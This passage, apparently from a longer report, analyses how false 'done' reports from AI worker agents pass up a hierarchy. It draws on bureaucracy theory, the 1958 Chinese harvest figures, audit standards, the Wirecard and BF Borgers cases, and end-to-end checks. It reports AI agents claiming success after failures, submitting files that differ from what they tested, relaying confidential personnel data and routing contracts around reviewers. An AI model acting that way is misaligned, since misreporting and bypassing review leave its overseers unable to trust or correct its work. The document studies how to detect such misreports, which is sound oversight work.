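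His example is an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." (A merge conflict arises when two people have changed the same part of a program in different ways.) This could be a fair account or a phrase that tends to prevent further questions, and the recipient can't tell which from the sentence alone. Now suppose the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that the team had removed. The recipient can open the older version and look for the reference. If the agent invented the reason, this check can expose it.

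An explanation that offers nothing to check may do more harm than good. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

An agent that needs approval tests its work against what it thinks the recipient will accept, and the recipient does the same with the next level up. If the lead usually asks whether the configuration file is right, the workers will learn to get the file right. Lumbroso argues that the gap between what agents think will be accepted and the actual task widens at every level. He supports this with reasoning and a few episodes, most from his own work, which he describes as illustrations and not controlled evidence.

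Economists had already made a similar argument about people. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, a former US diplomat, reasoned from the fact that an official's career depends on his immediate superior. The official cannot pass on everything he knows, and he has an incentive to choose what his superior will be glad to hear. His superior is in the same position when reporting to the next level up. In his account, the person at the top can end up with a false picture without anyone telling an outright lie.

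Anthony Downs developed the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He calculated that if each official in a seven-level hierarchy passes on half of what he receives, about 98% of the original information never reaches the top. Downs accepted this loss, because the top official could not read everything, but he worried that officials favour information that makes them look good, so what reaches the top is not a fair sample.

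Downs also saw that superiors defend themselves against distorted reports. A general was once a lieutenant and remembers how he embellished his own reports, so he discounts the ones he now receives. He can also use outside sources, give two offices overlapping duties so that he can compare their accounts, or bypass the middle levels and ask people at the bottom. Discounting is the easiest method because it needs no new information, but without new information it works only if the superior correctly guesses both the direction and the size of the distortion.

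### China's grain harvest of 1958

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years, severely tested this defence. The campaign depended on a large grain surplus to feed industrial workers, and local officials were under pressure to promise huge harvests and then to report them. In 1957, the Party had punished hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists", many of them for criticism it had invited, so few officials wanted to question a target. Local Party committees also took control of the statistical offices, the only other bodies that might have reported different figures.

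In the summer of 1958, newspapers announced one record harvest after another. The most famous came from Huanjiang county in Guangxi, which claimed about 65 tonnes of rice from a single *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare), more than 300 times an ordinary yield. Officials had dug up nearly ripe plants from many other fields and packed them into one. A visitor would have found a field full of rice, so even an inspection could support the false report if the officials chose what to show.

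Villages reported to communes, communes to counties, and counties to provinces, and at each level officials competed with their neighbours. By the time the Party's leaders met in Wuhan at the end of 1958, even they did not believe the harvest totals. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, later recalled that some at the meeting spoke of more than 500 million tonnes, and that Mao decided to publish a lower figure. That December, the Party announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes, roughly double the previous year's.

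In August 1959, it cut the figure to 250 million tonnes. Official statistics published decades later put the harvest at about 200 million tonnes, slightly more than in 1957. Before that cut, the leaders had discounted the reports much as Downs's general would, but their figure was still almost twice the real amount because nobody had gone back to weigh the grain.

The government then acted on the figure. It set a target of 525 million tonnes for 1959 and decided that China could grow its food on less land. Communal canteens served free meals, in many places without limits, and tens of millions of farmers went off to make steel and build dams while part of the crop rotted in the fields. The state also raised the amount it collected from the villages. The later official statistics show what happened:

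| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest (million tonnes) | 195 | 200 | 170 |
| Land sown with grain (million hectares) | 134 | 128 | 116 |
| Grain the state collected (million tonnes) | 48 | 59 | 67 |
| Grain exports (million tonnes) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The state took about a quarter of the harvest in 1957 and about 40% in 1959. It sold some of this back to the villages, but far too little.

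Within months, villages could not deliver their quotas, which contradicted the record of a huge harvest. Many officials trusted the record and took the shortage as evidence that peasants were hiding grain. In early 1959, they organised campaigns to find it, and Mao endorsed a report from Guangdong, where officials claimed to have uncovered large hidden stocks.

Peng had travelled through Hunan, his home province, and doubted the figures. In July 1959, at a Party meeting in Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter criticising the exaggeration. Mao had the letter circulated, Peng lost his post, and a new campaign began against officials who shared his views. The same meeting approved the cut to 250 million tonnes, which corrected part of the error. Local officials saw that criticism was punished and went on collecting grain against inflated reports. The harvest fell again in 1960, to about 144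 million tonnes.

Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. The false reports were one of several causes, and researchers still disagree about how much to attribute to them, to the fall in production and to the weather. But the decisions to sow less, export more and collect more all made sense only if the reported grain existed.

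## What the arithmetic says about errors that pass several levels

Suppose each of the 20 workers in the migration example has a 5% chance of sending a false "done". The report "20 of 20 complete" is right only if all 20 workers' reports are true, and the probability of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, at least one service is still using the old database. That may be more often than the manager expects, since only one report in 20 is false on average.

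This calculation treats the workers' mistakes as unrelated. If one server setting affected all 20 services, the manager would be misled less often, but about many more services at once.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 5% rate. In Advani's airline and retail tests, about 12% of success claims were false, and at that rate the manager's total would be wrong 92% of the time. In the telecom tests, less than half a percent were false, which would bring the figure below 10%. The size of the job matters too. At a rate of 5%, the total would be wrong 23% of the time for a migration of five services and more than 99% of the time for a migration of 100.

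### Adding checks

The detection probability of a check is the chance that it catches an error that is present. If a share q of reports is false and a check has detection probability d1, then a share q(1 − d1) gets past it. An independent second check stops a share d2 of what is left, and so on, so after three checks the surviving share is

r = q(1 − d1)(1 − d2)(1 − d3).

With n workers, the chance that at least one false report reaches the top is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Both formulas assume that someone fixes every error a check catches.

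| Checks | Share of reports still false | Chance that at least one of 20 is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% |
| Three independent checks that each catch 50% | 0.6% | 12% |
| One inspection of the work that catches 80% | 1% | 18% |

Three mediocre checks do slightly better than one good inspection. To get the chance of an error slipping through below 5%, the company would need five independent checks that each catch 50% of errors, or two that each catch 80%.

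These figures overstate how well the three checks work, because independent checks are hard to achieve. For the figures to hold, the second checker has to catch half of the errors that the first one missed, and it won't if both miss the same things. Agents that run on the same model tend to share blind spots, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents.

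Checkers also need a report detailed enough to check. The orchestrator and the manager, who are above the lead, receive no separate report on service 14, so they have no chance of catching an error in it, however careful they are. If the lead catches half of the errors, the chance of a false total is 40%, not 12%.

Researchers have seldom measured how much agents let through. *EAIR* (2026) tested business systems in which several AI agents work together. In one test, specialist agents disclosed confidential personnel information to an agent that relayed their answers. The relay passed on 70 of 73 disclosures, stopping about 4%. Three independent checks that weak would let 88% of errors through. In another test, agents routed a contract past the reviewer who had the relevant policy in 149 of 240 runs, but the failure continued through approval in only six. Neither test involved false status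 reports, but the difference between their results suggests that detection depends on how a company sets up the workflow, and that a figure from one workflow is a poor guide to another.

### The limit on reading reports

More readers can help only with errors that show up in the report. Suppose 30% of them do, for instance because a worker's numbers don't add up or it describes a test that could not have worked. In the other 70% of cases, the false report reads exactly like a true one. If k independent readers each catch a share d of the visible errors, the surviving share is

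r = q(0.7 + 0.3(1 − d)^k).

As k grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the 0.7 stays. With q at 5%, r can't fall below 3.5%, so the chance that the manager's total is wrong can't fall below 51%. One reader who catches half of the visible errors lowers that chance from 64% to 58%, and three such readers lower it to 53%. A hundred more would lower it by less than two percentage points in total. A single inspection that catches 80% of all errors, visible or not, lowers it from 64% to 18%.

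The 30% is also an assumption, and for a one-word report like "done" the true share is close to zero. A longer report gives a reader more to check, but it can still contain no sign of the problem. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Nobody could have discovered this from the report, but anyone with the records could have found it by comparing the files.

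That limit doesn't apply to a reader with access to the records. Yang and colleagues gave their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, the report and the records of the work that came before it. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which is the average of one score for faithful reports and one for unfaithful reports. Each score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The same model, given the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, scored about 13 points lower. Macro-F1 is not a detection probability, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

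Records are also limited to what the agent did and saw. The records for service 14 would be enough to mark "done" as unsupported, but they would not show that invoices were still going to the old database.

### What "done" is worth

The share of false reports depends on how often workers fail and what they report when they do. Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a probability, combines the two.

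Suppose a worker finishes 80 of 100 tasks and says "done" after all 80, but also after 18 of the 20 failures. The recipient gets 98 "done" messages, of which 80 (82%) are true. The recipient could already have been 80% confident that any given task was finished, so a "done" message from this worker adds almost no information. If the worker said "done" after only two of the 20 failures, 80 of the 82 "done" messages (98%) would be true.

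In general, if f is the share of failures after which the worker says "done", the recipient's confidence should be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2f).

The AppWorld agents that always wrote "success" have an f of 1, which leaves confidence at 80%. In Advani's airline and retail tests, f was a little under a half, which would raise it to about 90%. In the telecom tests it was 3%, which would raise it to 99%. (These combine Advani's rates with the assumed 80%, as the agents' actual success rates differed.)

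The difference between the two workers becomes much larger over a whole migration. If the manager reads 20 "done" messages, the chance that all 20 are true is about 2% when the workers hide 90% of their failures and 61% when they hide 10%, even though both groups fail at the same number of tasks. To raise the first group's chance to 61% by checking its reports, the company would need a check that catches 87% of the false ones.

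An admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports with unsupported claims said the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Twenty-one reports are too few to rule out exceptions, but the difference makes sense because an agent has little to gain from falsely reporting failure. A lead with limited time should therefore use it to check the work of those who say "done", although workers who report problems are more likely to get the attention.

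### What late discovery costs

The survival formula gives the same result whatever order the checks come in, because factors can be multiplied in any order, but the order greatly affects how much work repairs take.

Suppose each faulty piece of work takes an hour to redo. If nobody notices a fault, two other pieces come to rely on the faulty one, then two more rely on each of those, and somebody has to redo them all. The repair takes one hour at the start, three hours after one round of further work, seven after two rounds and 15 after three. Now put 80 false reports through four independent checks, one before each round and one at the end. One check is an inspection that catches 80% of the errors that reach it, and the other three each catch half. The company can put the inspection first or last.

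| When a check finds the error | Hours per repair | Errors found, inspection last | Total hours | Errors found, inspection first | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone relies on it | 1 | 40 | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| After one round | 3 | 20 | 60 | 8 | 24 |
| After two rounds | 7 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 28 |
| After three rounds | 15 | 8 | 120 | 2 | 30 |
| Never | | 2 | | 2 | |
| All repairs | | | 290 | | 146 |

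Two errors escape either way, but the company spends twice as long on repairs if it inspects last. In that case, the eight errors found at the end take three times as long to repair as the 40 found at the beginning.

Not all costs grow like this. If only one further piece of work relies on each result, the repair takes one, two, three and four hours, and if nothing relies on it, the cost doesn't grow at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that an error passed between agents often has wider consequences at each step, but it bases this on how such systems work, not on measurements.

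In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the whole run. An agent that discovers the error only when the symptom appears has done most of its work on a false basis.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy, and the restored agent would have followed it again. Restoring an agent also does not undo what it has done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. If the company discovers the problem with service 14 after a month, correcting the setting takes minutes, but somebody has to copy a month of invoices across and make sure no customer receives one twice.

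### Williamson's model of control loss

So far, each level has been a chance to catch an error. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) instead treated each level as a source of loss. He proposed that firms do not keep growing because the people at the top lose control as the number of levels rises.

He built on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each person reproducing the previous version. In one chain of 18 people, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, much as the number of service 14 disappears at the first summary. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

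*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) models control, written a, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. It always lies between 0 and 1. If a is the same at every step, a firm with n levels keeps a^(n−1) of the top manager's intentions. The migration example has four levels, so if a is 0.9, about 73% of what the manager intended gets done. Control can also differ between steps. In the paper's own example, 90% of instructions get through one step and 95% of those get through the next, leaving 85.5%.

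A firm adds levels anyway because they let it employ more people. If each supervisor directs s people, a new level multiplies the number of production workers by s, but it multiplies useful output by only a × s. The firm's profit is

(P − c)(as)^(n−1) − w·s^n / (s − b),

where P is the price of a unit of output, c is its cost apart from wages, w is a production worker's wage, and each level earns b times as much as the one below. The first term is income after other costs, and the second approximates the wage bill. Since wages grow faster than output, there is a number of levels beyond which profit falls.

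Small changes in the value of a greatly change the most profitable number of levels. Suppose each supervisor directs five people and earns 1.3 times their wage, and a unit of output brings in twice a production worker's wage after other costs. If a is 0.9, profit is highest with four levels, and a fifth level produces a loss. Raising a to 0.95 raises the most profitable number of levels to eight.

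Williamson's model covers instructions going down as well as information coming up, so a is not simply the accuracy of reports, but the model's logic still applies to them. A lead that summarises five reports can introduce new errors as well as catch old ones. If 5% of the incoming reports are false and the lead catches half of those, it removes 2.5 errors per 100 reports. It must therefore spoil fewer than about 2.6% of the true ones, or its summary will be less accurate than what it received. Later checkers have fewer errors to find but about as many true reports to spoil, so they must make fewer mistakes. After two such checks, only 1.25% of reports are still false, and a third checker must spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the true ones to improve accuracy.

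The model assumes that nothing systematically makes up for the losses. Marris and Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could do so. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their answer is good if the superior has only the message to go on, but weaker if the superior can look at the work, because a lead who queries the new database is no longer copying the worker's report and can learn something the worker never knew. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that loss of control need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss that too, citing a later mathematical refutation.

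They also extend the model over time. A badly informed manager asks the wrong questions, gets less useful answers and becomes even worse informed. In eight of ten simulated runs, each covering 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. However, the collapse did not appear in their first version, where answer quality fell in proportion to question quality. They considered that unrealistic and changed the model so that poor questions produced disproportionately poor answers. They support the change with experiments on memory and acknowledge that a model this simple proves nothing. It does suggest that accepting one false report can make the recipient worse at questioning the next, a danger that the survival formula leaves out.

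### Errors in teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares teams of AI agents with and without central coordination. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, each with about the same budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. In "independent" teams, three agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, an orchestrator directed three agents and cross-checked their output before combining it. The benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office tasks, planning in the game Minecraft, and two kinds of computer work.

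The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, compared with 1 for a single agent. The figure was 7.8 for teams whose agents debated with one another and 5.1 for teams that combined debate with central control. These results seem to strongly support checking reports at the point where they come together.

Kim and colleagues call what these figures measure "trace-level" amplification. They describe it as the extra computing work that results from coordination failures between agents, and they estimate it from the tokens in each run's records. The figures do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks. Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret, because independent agents don't communicate, the paper's own classification of errors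 lists no coordination failures for them, and they needed only 58% more turns than a single agent.

A separate "task-level" measure is closer to the question here. It divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent, and the paper puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give somewhat lower values for most teams:

| | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
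|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The results agree with the arithmetic in direction. Unchecked teams failed more often than teams that used an orchestrator or debate, and centralized teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. There, independent teams did about as well as single agents and centralized teams did 19% worse, but each combination attempted only 20 of its tasks.

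The structures also differ in ways other than checking. An orchestrator divides up the work and can send agents back for another round. Centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. An independent team's answer may contain a correct result next to two wrong ones, because nothing in the system chooses between them. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, centralized teams scored about half as well as a single agent despite their checks.

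Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find which features of a team predict its success. Trace-level amplification had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.658, where p is the chance of an association at least this strong if none existed). Its effect was not detectably larger on tasks with many tools (p = 0.332). Only its combination with the success rate of a single agent fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, at p = 0.022, and that result is not significant after the paper's correction for testing 19 predictors at once.

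The model could hardly have shown a clear effect, because the paper assigns one amplification value to each structure. Every independent team has a value of 17.2, regardless of its language model or task, so the data contain only five different values. Any other feature that differs between the five structures, such as the number of turns or messages, could explain the results about as well. Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences in performance better than the spread of errors does.

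## Looking at the work instead of the report: audit evidence and end-to-end checks

The calculations above assumed an inspection that catches 80% of errors. The share a real inspection catches depends on what the checker looks at and who supplied it. Financial auditors have detailed rules about both, because they face the manager's problem on a larger scale. A company's staff summarise millions of transactions in its accounts, and the auditor has to give an opinion on the accounts without redoing the bookkeeping.

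### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB standard AS 1105. Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 or a national version of it. Both standards describe the same seven ways to gather evidence.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people inside or outside the company | They may be wrong, or lying |
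| Inspection | Examines a document or an asset | Someone may have forged the document |
| Observation | Watches staff at work, for example counting stock | Staff may take more care while someone watches |
| Confirmation | Gets a written answer directly from an outside party, such as a bank | The outsider may not know, or may be part of the fraud |
| Recalculation | Redoes the arithmetic | The numbers in a correct sum may be false |
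| Re-performance | Repeats a procedure that staff carried out | The procedure may test the wrong thing |
| Analytical procedures | Compares figures with what other data would predict | Someone may have invented figures that fit |

Both standards mostly rank the sources of evidence and put these procedures in no fixed order. A knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than one inside it, an original document is more reliable than a copy, and the company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them. ISA 500 adds that a written record is more reliable than a spoken account. A bank statement is therefore more reliable if the bank sends it to the auditor than if the company forwards a scan. For such scans, AS 1105 now says the auditor should find out where the company got the information and how it handled it, and then test either whether the company altered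 it or whether the company's controls would have prevented that.

Under AS 1105, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself. ISA 500 has a slightly less strict version of this rule and explains that asking can reveal an error but ordinarily cannot establish that there is none.

Even good evidence about the items in a report can't show whether the report left anything out. Suppose the lead takes the list of five finished services and looks for each one's new records in the database. This would expose a service wrongly listed as moved, but not one missing from the list. To find a missing service, the lead has to start with the programs still connected to the old database and check that each is on the list. Auditors use separate tests for whether the things in the accounts exist and whether the accounts are complete.

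AS 1105 also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Asking all 20 workers again would give the manager 20 more "done" messages and no better evidence.

### When auditors may rely on someone else

Auditors also delegate work. A multinational group's accounts combine those of its many subsidiaries, which are often audited by other firms, called component auditors. Under ISA 600 (Revised), which applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023, the group auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group. It must establish that the component auditors are competent, have enough time and meet the ethical rules, including those on independence. It must also be involved in their work from planning onwards, judge whether their reports are adequate, and decide how much more of their working papers to review. If it has serious doubts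 about a component auditor, it must gather the evidence without that auditor's help.

Working papers record what an auditor examined and concluded. They should be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and found. A worker agent that reports "done" provides no such record unless someone asks for one.

Many companies also employ internal auditors to check their controls. ISA 610 allows an outside auditor to use their work if the internal auditors are competent, work systematically and have enough standing in the company to be objective, for instance because they report to the board and not to the managers they check. The outside auditor must then re-perform some of that work. AS 2605, the American standard, also requires the outside auditor to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and to test some of their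 work.

These conditions guard against different ways of being misled. An incompetent checker overlooks errors, one who depends on the people being checked may find errors and keep quiet, and one who never did the work has no findings to report. Re-performance can expose all of these problems, but only in the part the auditor repeats. Assessing the checker's competence and objectivity and reviewing the working papers give the auditor reasons to think the rest is similar.

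ISA 610 also requires the outside auditor to make the significant judgements and to use internal auditors less where the risk of error is high. AS 1105 has similar rules for specialists who work for the company, such as an engineer who estimates its oil reserves. The auditor tests the company data that the specialist used and evaluates the specialist's assumptions and methods. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence if the specialist's conclusion matters more, the risk of error is higher, the specialist is less skilled or the company has more influence over the specialist.

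This is the strongest developed case for accepting partly checked work. It avoids redoing everything, and the amount of checking depends on the reasons for trust and how much harm an error would do. In the migration, the lead could accept a test of a minor service from an agent that had no part in moving it, repeat a few of that agent's tests, and run its own test of the invoice service. The lead should give little weight to a worker's test of a service that the worker moved, because the worker is judging its own work.

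The lead's choice of which tests to repeat also matters. AS 2605 lets the auditor re-examine items that the internal auditors examined or examine similar ones. If the lead repeats a test on the same service and gets a different result, it has reason to doubt the report. Testing another service tells the lead about the migration but gives it no direct comparison with the checker's report.

The standards do not include a detection probability. They are based on professional experience, and an auditor can formally complete the steps while learning very little.

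### Wirecard: confirmations from the wrong source

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined Germany's main share index, the DAX, in 2018. It reported large revenues from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for it in countries where it had no licence. A trustee supposedly held much of the money for Wirecard in escrow accounts. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts through the 2018 financial year.

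For several years the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask OCBC whether it held the money, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC later said that neither of them had ever held an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

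The screenshots were copies, and the company under audit had supplied some of them. The trustee's confirmations looked more reliable because he was outside the company, but the bank was the party that could look up the balance. EY had accepted a report about the account from someone who, like a lead agent, stood between the auditor and the evidence.

The trustee nearly exposed the fraud in March 2016. People in Singapore, Dubai and Munich failed to coordinate their stories, and he made a statement that contradicted Wirecard's, according to The Irish Times (2023). Wirecard's managers hurried to find an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. AS 1105 requires auditors to resolve such contradictions. EY audited Wirecard under German rules, but the principle is the same. A second statement from the same trustee was a poor way to resolve the contradiction, and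 EY could have settled it by asking OCBC.

Wirecard's reported revenue rested on much the same sources as its reported cash. Martin Wambach, an auditor appointed by a German parliamentary committee to investigate, concluded that EY's data for 2018 were too coarse to check individual transactions. Only balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee supported the revenue, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. The cash and the sales appeared to confirm each other, but the evidence for both depended on the same few people.

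After press reports questioned Wirecard's business, the company hired KPMG in 2019 to investigate. KPMG asked for the underlying evidence and did not get it, and its April 2020 report described missing original documents and long delays. According to the NZ Herald, KPMG had received no bank statements to prove payments of about €1 billion to one escrow agent, and could not conclusively judge whether the bank confirmations were reliable.

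KPMG had been unable to establish whether the money existed. On the morning KPMG's report arrived, Wirecard told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that "incriminating evidence" of balance-sheet forgery had not been identified. An early Reuters report by Eckert and Amann repeated the claim, attributed it to Wirecard and did not mention the missing bank statements. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard described the partner revenues as "verified" and listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the documents provided.

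Some of the documents that did reach KPMG were false. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging papers KPMG had requested about a €50 million payment, but denied involvement in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). When an investigator asks a suspect company for a particular document, a forger there learns what to produce.

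By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to two banks in the Philippines, and had shown EY statements from them. In June 2020 both banks said the documents were fraudulent and carried forged signatures, according to Silicon Canals. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. On 22 June, Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, and it filed for insolvency later that week. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

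EY argued that even the most robust audit may not uncover this kind of fraud. Forgery does make inspection less useful, since a careful reader can approve a perfect fake. But the banks could check their own records instead of judging the forgeries. EY has also pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws. If these had stopped OCBC from answering, EY would at least have known that the bank had not confirmed the balance.

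Germany's audit regulator imposed a €500,000 fine on the audit firm, fines of €23,000 to €300,000 on individual auditors, and a two-year ban on new audits of public-interest companies, according to APAS (2023). All the penalties were subject to appeal. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich and denies the charges, maintaining that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

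### BF Borgers: sign-offs without reviews

EY gathered evidence from poor sources. BF Borgers, an American audit firm, recorded checks that had not taken place. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) found that the firm's failures affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period, 369 clients included the firm's audits or reviews in their filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that broke the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

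The owner, Benjamin Borgers, had staff copy working papers from earlier audits, change the dates and file them as records of the current ones. The papers described planning meetings that never took place. A reader who checked only whether the file was complete would have found no problem.

The papers also recorded several layers of approval. A staff auditor prepares the work, the partner in charge reviews it, and an engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the team, must approve it before the firm can issue its report. According to Securities Lawyer 101, Borgers gave one staff member usernames for all three roles, and that person signed each paper three times within seconds. The firm had no quality reviewer for at least 1,625 filings and disclosures, including 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly filings by companies.

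Three independent reviews can stop most errors, but the file looks the same if one person signs it three times without checking anything. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American association for audit firms, warned in its guidance on company controls that a sign-off by itself gives little or no evidence that a review worked. Auditors should look at what the reviewer investigated and how the reviewer resolved any differences. A real review usually leaves traces such as questions, corrections and disagreements.

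Someone with access to the records could have caught much of this without redoing an audit. The signatures were too close together in time for anyone to have read the papers between them, and comparing the file with the previous year's would have revealed the copying. US regulators' last review of the firm before the SEC's order had also found deficiencies in every audit it examined, according to Daily Maverick (2024). Meanwhile, clients and investors kept receiving signed audit reports.

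The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it. Former clients had to find new auditors, and the SEC gave them extra time to file quarterly reports, according to Mondo Visione. The clients' accounts may have been correct, but they no longer had a valid audit to support them.

### How often audits fall short

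Fraud is rare, but ordinary audits often lack evidence too. Each year, the PCAOB inspects a selection of audits by the largest firms. Its most serious published category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm approved the accounts or the company's controls without enough evidence for its opinion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives the combined rates for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

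| Year of inspection | Audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

A deficiency means that the auditor claimed more than its evidence supported. The company's accounts may still be right, just as some of the agents' unfaithful claims happened to be true. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates probably exaggerate the problem across all audits. Even so, inspectors found a serious lack of evidence in a fifth to a quarter of the audits they chose from 2022 to 2024, at firms with trained staff, written standards and several layers of review.

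Better audits may explain some of the fall to 8%, but probably not all of it, according to the post. If the trend of earlier years had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17%. EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a single year. With 64 audits tested at each firm, chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the same period, the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement, but nothing comparable about this larger one.

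Firms can contest draft findings before publication, and the board can change them. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The author suspects that the board removed some findings after objections, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts confidential, so the public cannot compare them with the final reports. The public has only a summary of what the inspectors saw in the audit files, and that summary passed through the board first.

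### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in networks, where no one was lying or trying to please a superior. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* which parts of a system should be responsible for reliability. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B.

Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, which reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. Something can go wrong at any step. A disk can return bad data, a program can make a mistake while copying, a processor can have a momentary fault, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either computer can crash halfway.

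Saltzer and colleagues prefer checking the result to making each step extremely reliable. Computer A stores a checksum with the file, a number calculated from its contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After B has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A sends the file again.

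This check covers every step between the disks, including steps where nobody expected trouble. B reads the file back from the disk before calculating the checksum, because a checksum calculated before writing would miss any later disk error. B then sends the checksum to A, which compares it with its own. If B only returned "file received correctly", A would have to rely on B's checking.

This check would be necessary even with a perfectly reliable network, because the network cannot detect errors on the disks. At M.I.T., packets travelled through intermediate computers called gateways, with a checksum on each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers who knew this assumed that their data was safe. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory. The checksums protected data only between gateways,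 so the next gateway received a damaged packet with a matching checksum. People had repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through this gateway. Some of the files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

The checksum on each hop showed only that one gateway had received what another had sent, so every checksum could be correct while the file was wrong. Similarly, every message in the migration could arrive unaltered while the invoices still went to the old database.

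Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt to the sender when a message reached the destination computer. These receipts were of little use to application programs because they did not show whether the other program had acted on the message. Similarly, when a worker agent's command to restart a service returns without an error, the command has arrived, but the service may still have the old address.

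For the migration, an end-to-end check would test whether the company can do without the old database. The manager could block access to it for ten minutes at a quiet time and see what breaks. Service 14 would fail as soon as it tried to save an invoice, and any unlisted service would fail when it tried to use the database. The manager would not need to trust any of the 25 agents' reports. The test could still miss a program that runs only at the end of the month, so the manager would have to include such programs in the test or keep the old database for longer.

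### When checks along the way are worth having

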